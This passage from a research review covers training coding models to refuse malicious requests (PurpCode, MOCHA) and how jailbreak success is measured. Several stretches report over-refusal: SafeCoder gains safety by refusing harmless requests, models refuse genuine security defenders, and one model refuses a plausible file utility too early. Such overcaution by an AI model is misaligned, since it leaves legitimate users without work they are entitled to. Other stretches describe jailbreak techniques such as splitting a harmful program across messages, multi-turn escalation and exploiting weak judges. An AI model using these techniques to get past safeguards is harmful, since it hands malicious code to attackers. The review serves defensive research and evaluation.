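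### Equal rewards and the value of disguised prompts

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Programs use a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes in its account of GRPO. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from those answers.

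The model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers earn the same reward. This happens with a malicious request that it always refuses, where every answer is safe and earns 1, and with one that it always answers harmfully, where every answer earns 0. In secure-coding tasks, it also happens with a harmless prompt that the model always refuses, because every answer earns 0.8. Reinforcement learning on that prompt cannot correct the refusal, because the model never produces a better answer to compare it with.

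Liu and colleagues tried to limit this waste in two ways. They left out of reinforcement learning any rule-learning prompt that the model had passed more than 70% of the time, meaning on at least six of eight answers. They also adjusted how many prompts they fetched for each batch, counting a prompt as useful if its answers earned unequal rewards. If a share l of the last batch was useful and the team wants n useful prompts in the next, it fetches n / l prompts. For example, if half the prompts were useful and the target is 100, it fetches 200.

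DAPO, an earlier method for the same problem, keeps drawing small batches until it has enough useful prompts, then discards the surplus. On a 14-billion-parameter model, DAPO discarded 6,600 of 43,500 useful prompts, and each update took 694 seconds on average, compared with 611 for PurpCode's method. The model trained with PurpCode's method also scored higher on seven of eight tests.

This suggests a reason for including jailbreaks that the team does not spell out. A disguise can turn a request that the model already refuses reliably into one that it can learn from. If a model refuses a plain malicious request 99% of the time, gives harmful help otherwise, and answers eight times independently, the chance that all eight rewards are equal is 0.99⁸ + 0.01⁸, or about 92%, so the prompt is useful only about 8% of the time. If a disguise lowers the refusal rate to 70%, that chance falls to 0.7⁸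 + 0.3⁸, or about 6%, and the prompt is useful about 94% of the time.

This is an inference from the formula, as Liu and colleagues did not report how often plain and disguised prompts gave unequal rewards. If it is right, stronger disguises are not always better for training, because one that always works is as useless as one that never does. The best prompts succeed only some of the time, and which prompts do so will change as the model improves, so a fixed collection of jailbreaks should become less useful during training. The team also made its jailbreaks against Llama-3.3-70B, so it could not have known in advance which ones would sometimes succeed against Qwen2.5-32B.

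Rule learning does not have this limitation, because a model that would have refused anyway can still imitate a well-reasoned refusal and may learn to reason better from it.

### What each stage changed

The team tested the 32-billion-parameter model before training and after each stage. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
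|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| Secure code, red-team conversations | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Secure and working code, CWEval (Python) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| No malicious assistance, red-team conversations | 94.7 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| Harmless requests that sound like cyberattacks, answered | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| XSCode, answered with secure code | 86.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
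| Ordinary programming, HumanEval+ | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |

The gains on vulnerable code are large, and the CodeLMSec results are some evidence that the model did not just learn to pass CodeGuru's checks, because CodeLMSec uses a different analyser, CodeQL. The model also improved in programming languages outside the training data. On a test of secure code in eight languages, its score rose from 74.6% to 94.3% for Python, the language of the training prompts, from 48.5% to 83.0% for Java, and from 56.4% to 66.1% for C.

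PurpCode-32B does less well on CWEval. Its score rose from 40% to 48%, a gain of about two tasks if the benchmark has about 25, as the four-point steps between scores suggest. The final score was the lowest in the contest report's comparison, behind DeepSeek-R1 (84%), Claude Sonnet 4 (76%), OpenAI's o4-mini (75%) and two Qwen3 models (56% and 52%). Liu and colleagues attributed this to weaker general programming ability. The later paper leaves CWEval out of its comparison with these models.

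Rule learning by itself made the 32-billion-parameter model refuse more than a third of the harmless requests that sounded like cyberattacks. Reinforcement learning then brought the refusal rate below its level before rule learning. The 14-billion-parameter version did not become overcautious after rule learning, so the 32-billion-parameter model's excess refusals may not be a regular effect of the method. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues found reinforcement learning ineffective without rule learning, because the untrained model could not produce safety reasoning good enough to reward.

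### SafeCoder, ProSec and over-refusal

To compare recipes fairly, Liu and colleagues applied PurpCode and two earlier methods aimed at secure code, SafeCoder and ProSec, to the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. SafeCoder trains on pairs of secure and insecure programs with a specially designed objective, while ProSec, which is newer, focuses on better training data.

| Test | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
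|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, red-team conversations | 47.9 | 67.9 | 58.0 | 79.3 |
| Secure and working code, CWEval (Python) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Safe replies to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 96.2 |
| XSCode, answered with secure code | 83.9 | 51.1 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 86.8 | 23.2 | 87.2 | 96.8 |

SafeCoder's safety came largely from over-refusal, as is also clear from its score on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming keywords. ProSec kept the model helpful and slightly improved its programming, but the share of harmful replies to requests for help with cyberattacks rose from 0.9% to 17.5%. Training the model to write more secure code, without training it on when to refuse, apparently weakened refusals it had already learned.

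PurpCode's score on that test also fell, from 99.1% to 96.2%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to randomness on a test that has become too easy. But with 1,000 tasks, a rise from 9 harmful replies to 38 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Variation between training runs is a better explanation, because the 14-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO's sampling scored 99.2% and the 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly.

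The team built XSCode because the existing test of over-refusal in cybersecurity used wordy prompts and focused on requests that looked like attacks, while ordinary developers often ask short questions that merely contain a security term. The team generated about 5,000 candidate prompts from the vocabulary of individual weaknesses. An automatic filter removed unnatural ones, and the graduate students selected from the rest.

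PurpCode-32B scored 93.5% on XSCode, ahead of the other five models, which ranged from 84.7% to 87.6%. But XSCode also penalises flaws that CodeGuru finds, and PurpCode was trained against CodeGuru, so its lead may come as much from cleaner code as from fewer refusals. On the older test, which measures refusal more directly, PurpCode-32B answered 92.7% of harmless requests, behind Claude Sonnet 4 at 96.1% and DeepSeek-R1 at 94.0%. The tests give good evidence that PurpCode does not depend on over-refusal for its safety, but not that it refuses less than every rival.

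### Jailbreaks in one message

The jailbreak tests covered only malicious assistance. Liu and colleagues compared PurpCode-32B with three models current in 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Every model received the same system prompt listing allowed and disallowed content. PurpCode had trained with a nearly identical prompt, which may have given it a small advantage.

The figures are defence success rates, in per cent.

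| Attack | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4 | PurpCode-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts, no disguise | 91.8 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| Public jailbreak templates | 96.3 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| ArtPrompt (template) | 77.3 | 88.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| h4rm3l (template) | 86.6 | 89.4 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| AutoDAN (search) | 74.5 | 91.3 | not tested | 95.5 |
| LAA (search) | 14.1 | 63.9 | not tested | 95.7 |
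| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 70.1 | 54.1 | 95.1 | 87.8 |

ArtPrompt hides a revealing word by drawing it with keyboard characters. AutoDAN and LAA need the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The team could not get these probabilities for Claude Sonnet 4, which it accessed through an Amazon service.

PurpCode-32B did well against every single-turn attack. It stayed within two points of Claude Sonnet 4 on the templates, and neither search method succeeded more than 4.5% of the time. The LAA result is the most impressive, given how badly both Qwen3 models did against that attack. The team had trained the model on templates and on search results from h4rm3l, but the paper does not list AutoDAN or LAA among the methods used to produce the training data. Some of the resistance therefore probably carried over to attacks that were not in the training data.

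How much of it came from the training is unclear, because the comparison omits both Qwen2.5-32B, the model that PurpCode started from, and PurpCode after rule learning alone. The Qwen3 models are a poor substitute because they are from a different generation and were trained differently.

### The result on conversations

In ActorAttack, a program gradually escalates a conversation, choosing each step based on the model's replies. PurpCode-32B gave harmful help for 0.2% of the plain requests and 12.2% of the ActorAttack conversations. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose only slightly, from 4.3% to 4.9%, while Qwen3-235B's rose from 3.9% to 45.9%.

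How well a model resists plain requests does not reliably predict how well it resists attacks spread over a conversation. Qwen3-235B scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on plain requests but 41 points lower on ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack. It also scored lower on ActorAttack than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. The multi-turn attack is not the hardest for every model, since Qwen3-32B withstood a far larger share of the ActorAttack conversations than of the LAA prompts.

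The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 needs caution because Liu and colleagues' contest report gave its ActorAttack score as 70.7%, not 95.1%, and presented PurpCode as the strongest of the four models. The two Qwen3 scores also differ between the versions, one up by almost 14 points and the other down by almost seven, while PurpCode's 87.8% is the same in both. The team does not explain the changes. Results from an attack that adapts to each reply will vary from run to run, but a shift of 24 points suggests a change in the set-up. PurpCode's drop from 99.8% to 87.8% is therefore more reliable than its rank among the four models.

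Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model did less well on conversations because its reinforcement learning used only single-turn prompts. This is plausible, but no experiment isolates it. Testing it properly would require training two copies of the model on equal amounts of data, with conversations in only one set, and attacking both. The team also did not run ActorAttack on the model at earlier stages, so the effect of reinforcement learning on this result is unknown. The small share of malicious-assistance prompts in the reinforcement learning stage could also explain the weaker result.

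The model may have trained on some conversations, but Liu and colleagues do not state whether any of their 6,500 multi-turn jailbreaks went into rule learning. The instructions for that stage, printed in an appendix, allow for conversations. Under them, the model must judge the latest request in light of the conversation so far, and consider that malicious intent can emerge over several turns that look harmless at first. But the example printed there has only one user message, and the team gives no count of conversations in the training data.

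Other results count against a simple version of the explanation. The red-team conversations in the earlier tables also run over several messages, up to five each. University teams wrote them for the Amazon contest to defeat PurpCode's 8-billion-parameter version. On these conversations, reinforcement learning with single prompts raised the 32-billion-parameter model's share of secure code from 63.2% to 77.6%, so some of the benefit did carry over from single prompts. This transfer may be easier for vulnerable code, because the flaw is visible in the program regardless of what the user said earlier.

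For malicious assistance, PurpCode-32B gave safe replies in 98.2% of the same conversations, more than the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 at 91.8%. These conversations were an easier test than ActorAttack, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The contest also rewarded attackers for drawing out vulnerable code, so many of the conversations may have asked for nothing malicious, and even Qwen2.5-32B without PurpCode's training was safe in 94.7% of them. The attackers had also written their messages for a different model, whereas ActorAttack adapts its messages to the model it is attacking.

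The appendix includes one five-message conversation that PurpCode-32B handled well. It starts with innocent questions about connected household devices, which the model answers briefly and safely. Qwen3-235B gives longer, more detailed answers and then provides a guide to attacking such devices, which PurpCode refuses to write. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusal to PurpCode's restraint in its earlier replies. But the fifth message openly asks for the guide, and in its reasoning about that message the model treats the earlier content as harmless and objects to the new request. It could therefore have refused based on that message alone. If the user had never stated the purpose, the model would have had to infer it from the messages taken together.

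## MOCHA: harmful coding tasks divided among several messages

When a user never states a harmful purpose, the model has to infer it from requests that each look like ordinary programming. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) presents a large collection of such cases for both testing and training. The paper comes from the same Illinois team as PurpCode and appeared in the same month, July 2025. Its main addition is to split a harmful task across several messages in a single conversation. A language model divides a program that other models should refuse to write into two to five smaller coding requests, which the tested model receives in order.

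Decomposition can hide a harmless secret, such as a surprise party. The planner could ask for code that sorts a list of names, then for code that groups the addresses by district, then for code that prints a card for everyone on the list except one person. Only the last request gives any sign of a surprise, and a shop could make the same request to exclude a customer who has opted out.

### From 387 phrases to more than 10,000 prompts

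The collection covers 13 categories of malicious software, including ransomware and spyware. For these categories, the team gathered 387 seed phrases, each naming one variant of a threat, and added definitions and real cases. DeepSeek-R1 turned each phrase into one to five plain harmful requests, at least half of which ask outright for code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked that the requests were malicious and rejected only one. The researchers also read more than 100 of them. After these checks, 1,821 seed prompts remained.

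DeepSeek-R1 then wrote the disguised versions. It produced 5,430 single-turn jailbreaks, about three per seed prompt, using a list of 17 known strategies. It also produced 3,601 multi-turn jailbreaks, about two per seed prompt. Half of these conversations add disguised wording to the smaller requests, and the other half rely on decomposition alone. Comparing the two halves would show how effective decomposition is by itself, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the results separately.

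Conversations make up a third of MOCHA, a far larger share than in PurpCode's main collection. Like MOCHA, the extra material the PurpCode team wrote for its small contest model covers 13 kinds of malicious program, so it probably comes from the same work.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the messages in each conversation in advance. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, this means the attack cannot adapt to the tested model's replies. The advantage is that the same conversation can be used to test any model.

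The MOCHA team licenses the data for non-commercial research. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 public sets of malicious coding prompts, including MOCHA, and found that none limits access to vetted researchers, so anyone who wants ready-made attacks can download them too.

### A label for every turn

Each message in a MOCHA conversation has one of four labels: benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious. The label describes the conversation up to that point, so the same sentence can be labeled benign as the first message and highly suspicious as the fourth.

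DeepSeek-R1 assigned the labels as it wrote the conversations. Its instructions required at least two different labels in each conversation, but the last one didn't have to be "malicious", so some conversations may end while the purpose is still in doubt. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 400 test prompts were malicious in intent, but this doesn't establish at which message a conversation changes from one label to the next.

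One way to find out whether the labels are reliable is to have several people label the same conversations independently. Fleiss's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of comparisons between two raters in which they agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. If the raters use four labels equally often, P_e is 0.25. If they agreed 70% of the time, κ would be only 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6. Zhou and colleagues report no such figure for their turn labels. Young and Moody found that none of the 13 sets reports such a figure even for the simpler question of whether a model refused.

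### The right moment to refuse

Suppose a harmful program has five parts, and users ask for them one at a time. Many ordinary programs need part 1, fewer need parts 1 and 2, and none need all five. The following invented numbers show how 10,000 conversations might go.

| Request | Label so far | Harmless users who get this far | Attackers who get this far | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
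| 1 | Benign | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | Benign | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 3 | Slightly suspicious | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 4 | Highly suspicious | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | Malicious | 0 | 10 | 100% |

A model that refuses at request 3 leaves each attacker with only two parts of the code but turns away 90 harmless users. If it waits until request 4, it turns away only ten harmless users, but each attacker has three parts. If it waits until request 5, it turns away no harmless users, but each attacker has four parts and may be able to write the fifth without help.

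The choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the chance that the user is an attacker, H the harm of giving an attacker the next part, and C the cost of refusing a harmless user. Refusing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

If H is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and the model should refuse at request 3. If H is only twice C, the threshold is 1/3, and the model should refuse at request 4. Two developers could agree on every label and still choose different points at which the model should refuse. The labels help estimate p, but H depends on things like how hard the remaining parts are to write.

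In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the risk of a conversation from 1 to 5 before each reply. In training, a score one step too low earned −0.4 and a score one step too high earned −0.2, so the researchers treated missing an attack as the worse mistake. A score of 3 leads to a cautious reply that stays on the subject but within limits. Such a reply might suit request 3 better than full help or refusal.

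*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes TurnGate, a separate monitor that reads the conversation and the model's pending reply, and blocks the first reply that would enable harm. TurnGate focuses on what the reply supplies more than on the user's likely motive. It still needs a threshold for blocking, because even part 1 contributes something to the harmful program.

Zhou and colleagues want a model to help until the malicious purpose is evident, and they write that their trained model does so. One of their examples suggests that it can refuse sooner. The model helps with two requests and refuses the third, although the first three together could describe an ordinary file utility and the malicious purpose becomes clear only in the fourth. A security reviewer might welcome the early refusal, but it would frustrate a programmer building such a utility.

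An early refusal does less harm if the user can explain and then get help. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become useful again after such a clarification, and cites earlier findings that they often ignore helpful context. Explaining can also make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the user's authorization or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate on that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorized, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. These requests were single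 messages, and a model might respond differently to an explanation that follows a refusal.

### The fall from single messages to conversations

Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them from 2024 and all since overtaken. Most models did fairly well on the seed prompts. The rejection rate fell sharply for single-turn jailbreaks and again for conversations. From single-turn to multi-turn prompts, it dropped by 54.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 45.0 for GPT-4o and 37.5 for Claude 3 Haiku. (The list of tested models has Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, which is probably the one meant.)

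A smaller drop is not necessarily a good sign. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, rejected only 5% of the test prompts on average, so its rejection rate had little room to fall. Across all the models, the average rejection rate ranged from 2.5% for StableCode-3B to 54.5% for Amazon Nova Pro.

The scoring makes the drop somewhat hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues count even partial help as a failure, but they do not explain how this applies to the opening requests of a conversation, where helping is correct. A model that supplied four parts and refused the fifth could pass or fail, depending on how the rule is applied. The researchers also did not run the code, so they could not check that the parts would work together, which the attack needs to cause harm.

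The prompts may also differ in whether they ask for code, not only in the number of messages. Up to half of MOCHA's seed prompts may ask for something else, whereas decomposition always produces coding tasks. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests, in which 13 code models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but complied considerably more often with requests for harmful programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 points. Some of the drop could therefore come from asking for code. The attacker's effort and the choice of judge can also change such gaps.

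### Training on MOCHA with LoRA

The team then trained nine open models on the collection, using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, its weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a much smaller correction to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, so B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 32 adjusts 262,144, or 1.6% as many. The setting α controls the size of the correction. Zhou and colleagues used a rank of 32 and an α of 16, so they halved the product BA before adding it. They applied LoRA only to the matrices in the model's attention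 layers, which determine how much each earlier word affects the current one.

The researchers trained each model for one pass over 10,084 MOCHA prompts, mixed with 10,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve its coding skill. They left one category out of the training data: logic bombs, hostile code that stays inactive until a certain date or event. They chose this category because an automatic comparison of the 13 definitions showed it was the most unlike the rest.

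The results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, are below, in per cent. The coding score is the average of two standard tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Test | Original | With safety system prompt | After LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, categories in the training data | 60.0 | 63.0 | 88.5 |
| Rejection, logic bombs | 38.0 | 49.5 | 71.0 |
| Average rejection | 49.0 | 56.3 | 79.8 |
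| Coding score | 80.1 | 80.3 | 79.3 |

The gain on logic bombs was slightly larger than on the familiar categories, so the model had learned more than a list of 12 forbidden subjects. But DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the logic bomb prompts, using the same strategies, so the test doesn't show how the model handles new kinds of disguise.

Across the nine models, the average rejection rate rose by about 25 points and the average coding score fell by about one point. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the largest drop in coding score, 3.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.3. Larger models were not always safer after training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with a rejection rate of 53.5%, below the 3-billion-parameter model's 61.0%.

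None of these averages separates conversations from single prompts, so the paper does not show how far training closed the gap that MOCHA exposed. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B do allow a rough lower limit on its rejection rate for conversations after training. It failed to reject 23 of the 200 prompts in the familiar categories. If a third of those prompts were conversations, as in the whole collection, and all 23 failures were conversations, it would still have rejected about 65% of the conversations. That would be a real improvement, since the original model rejected at most about 46% of conversations, given its drop of 54.1 points.

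The trained models also rejected more requests from four public sets of malicious prompts, by an average of 21.8 points on RMCBench, 25.2 on MaliciousGPT, 1.6 on AdvBench and 12.6 on HarmBench. (Zhou and colleagues report higher averages, from 2.0 to 32.4, apparently because they divided the total for nine models by seven.) AdvBench left almost no room for improvement because every model already rejected at least 94% of its requests. Other people wrote these four sets, so they are better evidence of generalisation than the logic bomb test. But they contain only single-turn prompts, so they don't independently test whether the models reject harmful requests in multi-turn conversations.

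### Why a safety system prompt achieved little

Using a system prompt takes far fewer resources than training. In this experiment, the system prompt told the model to reject anything that appeared malicious and otherwise to be accurate and helpful. It raised the average rejection rate across the nine models by only about 3.5 percentage points. The largest increase was from 14.3% to 28.5%, for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rate hardly changed for the DeepSeek models and fell for two small models.

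Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a prompt works best in a model that already has some safety training. The prompt's wording probably mattered too, because an instruction to reject what appears malicious does little against a request designed to appear harmless.

The prompt did not reduce coding scores in most of the models, and newer evidence also suggests that security instructions can cause few refusals of harmless tasks. *SkillShield* (2026), a method for writing security instructions for coding agents, compares them with five other defences on 731 harmless software tasks. None of those five led any of six models to refuse a task on safety grounds. SkillShield's instructions caused refusals in at most 0.68% of tasks in 32 of 36 configurations. The other four all used broad principles drawn from past failures, and in the worst case Qwen3 refused 16.3% of the tasks. Rules that named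 specific dangerous commands caused far fewer refusals, because ordinary tasks rarely contain those commands. Such rules would not help much against decomposition, where each request can avoid every listed command.

### What the coding tests miss

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ consist of short, self-contained programming problems that have little to do with security, so a model could refuse every question about passwords or malware without lowering its score. After rule learning, PurpCode-32B scored almost as well on HumanEval+ as before, although it refused far more harmless requests.

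Zhou and colleagues report no test of over-refusal in the main results or appendices, and do not list the omission among their limitations. Their closest evidence is a few printed conversations in which the trained model helps with the early requests. The gap is surprising because Liu and colleagues, on the same team, ran several such tests on PurpCode.

A model could raise its rejection rate on this training mixture partly by refusing anything that sounds like security work. The harmless half of the mixture came from general programming collections, with no set of legitimate security requests to balance the malicious ones. The opening messages of decomposed conversations give the model some practice at helping, but mostly with tasks that have no obvious connection to security.

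Three of the models Zhou and colleagues tested also appear in the study of student defenders. The figures are the percentages of requests each model refused.

| Model | Harmful MOCHA prompts | Genuine defensive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.3 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.0 | 6.6 |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, so the model that refused the most attacks also refused the most requests from defenders. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the two teams counted refusals differently. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers that avoided useful detail. Defenders were refused most often on the tasks where they most needed help, with refusal rates of 43.8% for securing systems and 34.3% for analysing malware.

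The coding tests also use single prompts, while MOCHA trains models on conversations. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* reports that, across 30 models, the share of correct and secure programs drops by 15–20% when ordinary tasks extend over several turns. Models therefore have some trouble with long exchanges even when no attacker is involved. HumanEval+ cannot measure whether training on MOCHA reduces or worsens this trouble.

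Testing for over-refusal in conversations requires harmless conversations that look suspicious. Miah and colleagues made 600 for TRACE by taking sensitive but harmless requests and adding up to three earlier exchanges that lead towards them step by step. Training on these discourages a model from treating every gradual approach to a sensitive subject as an attack. The training also included 4,000 hostile conversations and 2,400 on ordinary subjects. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, and the trained model complied with 93.3% of the harmless requests in tests of over-refusal. TRACE covers harmful requests in general, though, and a security engineer who asks for a legitimate tool one part at a time would be a harder case.

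## Comparing single-turn and multi-turn attacks fairly

Zhou and colleagues found that the models they tested rejected far fewer of MOCHA's harmful requests in conversations than in single messages. But besides changing where the evidence of intent appears, a conversation often gives the attacker extra attempts, and it can produce replies that are partly helpful and partly cautious, which judges find hard to classify. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to keep the harmful goals, the number of attempts and the judge the same, but they rarely do all three in published comparisons.

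### How extra attempts raise the success rate

Suppose an attack works 20% of the time. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it succeeds at least once in five tries 67% of the time. For K independent tries that each succeed with probability p,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, although repeating the attack doesn't make it any better.

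The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but real requests differ. Two models might each give harmful help for 20 of 100 requests on the first try, so a test with one try per request would score them the same. If every request has a 20% chance of success on each try against the first model, about 67 will have succeeded after five tries. If the second model always answers the same 20 requests and never answers the rest, its count stays at 20.

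Unequal numbers of tries have distorted published comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which one attack scored 89% against Llama 2 and another scored 31%. The higher score came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the lower one came from a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its replies unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. The judges were not identical, and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, but the best jailbreak apparently gained little over repeating a plain request.

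### Disagreement among judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the results with three judges. One attack translated each request into a language that is rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when a program counted every reply without a known refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing each reply was. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

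No judge was always the strictest. A trained classifier gave another attack a success rate of zero, while the language model gave it 37.3%.

Researchers can find out which judges are right by comparing their verdicts with people's. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) does this for 596 replies. It reports precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

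A judge's reported rate equals the true rate multiplied by the judge's recall and divided by its precision. On these replies, the classifier therefore overstated attack success by about 17%, while the chat model with the lowest recall would have reported less than a tenth of the true rate. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) also found that all the small judges it tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, under-reported harmful help. On one set of replies, these judges found none, although people and larger judges found a substantial amount.

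Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison, because its errors can depend on which model wrote the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful help half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies. For one model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%.

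Extra attempts make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and the attacker gets 50 tries, the chance of at least one false success is nearly 40%. An attack that keeps trying until the judge flags a reply will find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether newer attacks succeed more often or are just better at exploiting judges. Human labelling, as in the Amazon contest, avoids some of these errors but takes more time and money. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, reports results from several judges because their verdicts agreed only moderately.

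### MT-JailBench and the ranking of attacks

MT-JailBench (Zhang et al., May 2026) tested how much budgets and judges affect the results of five published multi-turn attacks. It used four target models and 159 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard collection. Each attack first ran with the settings from its original paper, up to a total of 50 exchanges with the target. It then ran with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The paper also compared the verdict of each attack's usual judge with a stricter rule under which three judges all had to rate the attack a success.

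These are the attack success rates against GPT-5, in per cent.

| Attack | Original budget, usual judge | Equal limits, usual judge | Original budget, all three judges | Equal limits, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
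| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

With the original settings, Chain of Attack ranks first and Crescendo last. With equal limits and three judges, X-Teaming ranks first, Crescendo rises to second, and Foot-in-the-Door, the method behind PurpCode's training conversations, drops from second to last. Foot-in-the-Door loses less than six points from the limits but 59 from the stricter judging. X-Teaming loses about 25 points from the limits and fewer from the judging. On each of the other three target models, Crescendo rises from fourth of five with the original settings to first with equal limits and three judges.

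Small differences in these results mean little. Crescendo scored five points higher against GPT-4o with the tighter limits, but that is a difference of only about eight goals and is probably due to chance.

The three-judge rule also tends to lower the measured success rates. If each judge recognised 90% of real successes and their mistakes were independent, all three would agree on only 73% of them. Equal limits measure how efficiently an attack uses ten exchanges, but a real attacker may be able to start again as often as necessary, so the original budgets may better represent a patient attacker.

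Unequal budgets matter less when researchers compare a model before and after training. In their tests of TRACE, Miah and colleagues allowed X-Teaming three conversations of up to seven turns, Crescendo three of up to ten, and another attack six attempts. These differences make it hard to tell which attack is strongest. But if the original and the trained model face the same attacks with the same limits, the fall in the success rate is still some evidence of the training's effect.

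In MT-JailBench, changing only the judges moved one attack's success rate against GPT-5 by 60 points, more than the largest drop reported for MOCHA. MT-JailBench includes no single-turn attacks, so it cannot measure the gap between single messages and conversations, but this result shows how large the errors in such a measurement could be.

### MultiBreak: the same goals in one message or several

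In *MultiBreak* (May 2026), Song, Liu and colleagues compare the two kinds of attack directly. Their collection contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They used another system to write single-turn jailbreaks for the same goals, then tried every prompt once. The conversations succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of messages, reaching 44.8 points in one category of harm with six messages.

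Single-turn and multi-turn attacks got equal effort in the test but not in the preparation. A language model wrote conversations, and the researchers tried them on several models. They kept the ones that succeeded often enough, rewrote promising failures and discarded the rest. They describe no such selection for the single-turn prompts. The test therefore compares conversations that had already succeeded with single messages that had no such record, and some of the multi-turn lead must come from that selection. The 44.8-point figure is also biased because Song and colleagues looked for it among the five categories where single messages had done worst. Categories picked for their low scores tend to score higher in a second test even if nothing has changed.

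MultiBreak also reports success rates for repeated tries. Against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with a small GPT model as judge, the success rate was 26.6% after one try, 66.5% after five and 77.9% after ten. If the tries were independent, the rates after five and ten would be 79% and 95%. Repetition therefore helped a great deal, but less than it would have if the tries were independent, presumably because some conversations had almost no chance of success.

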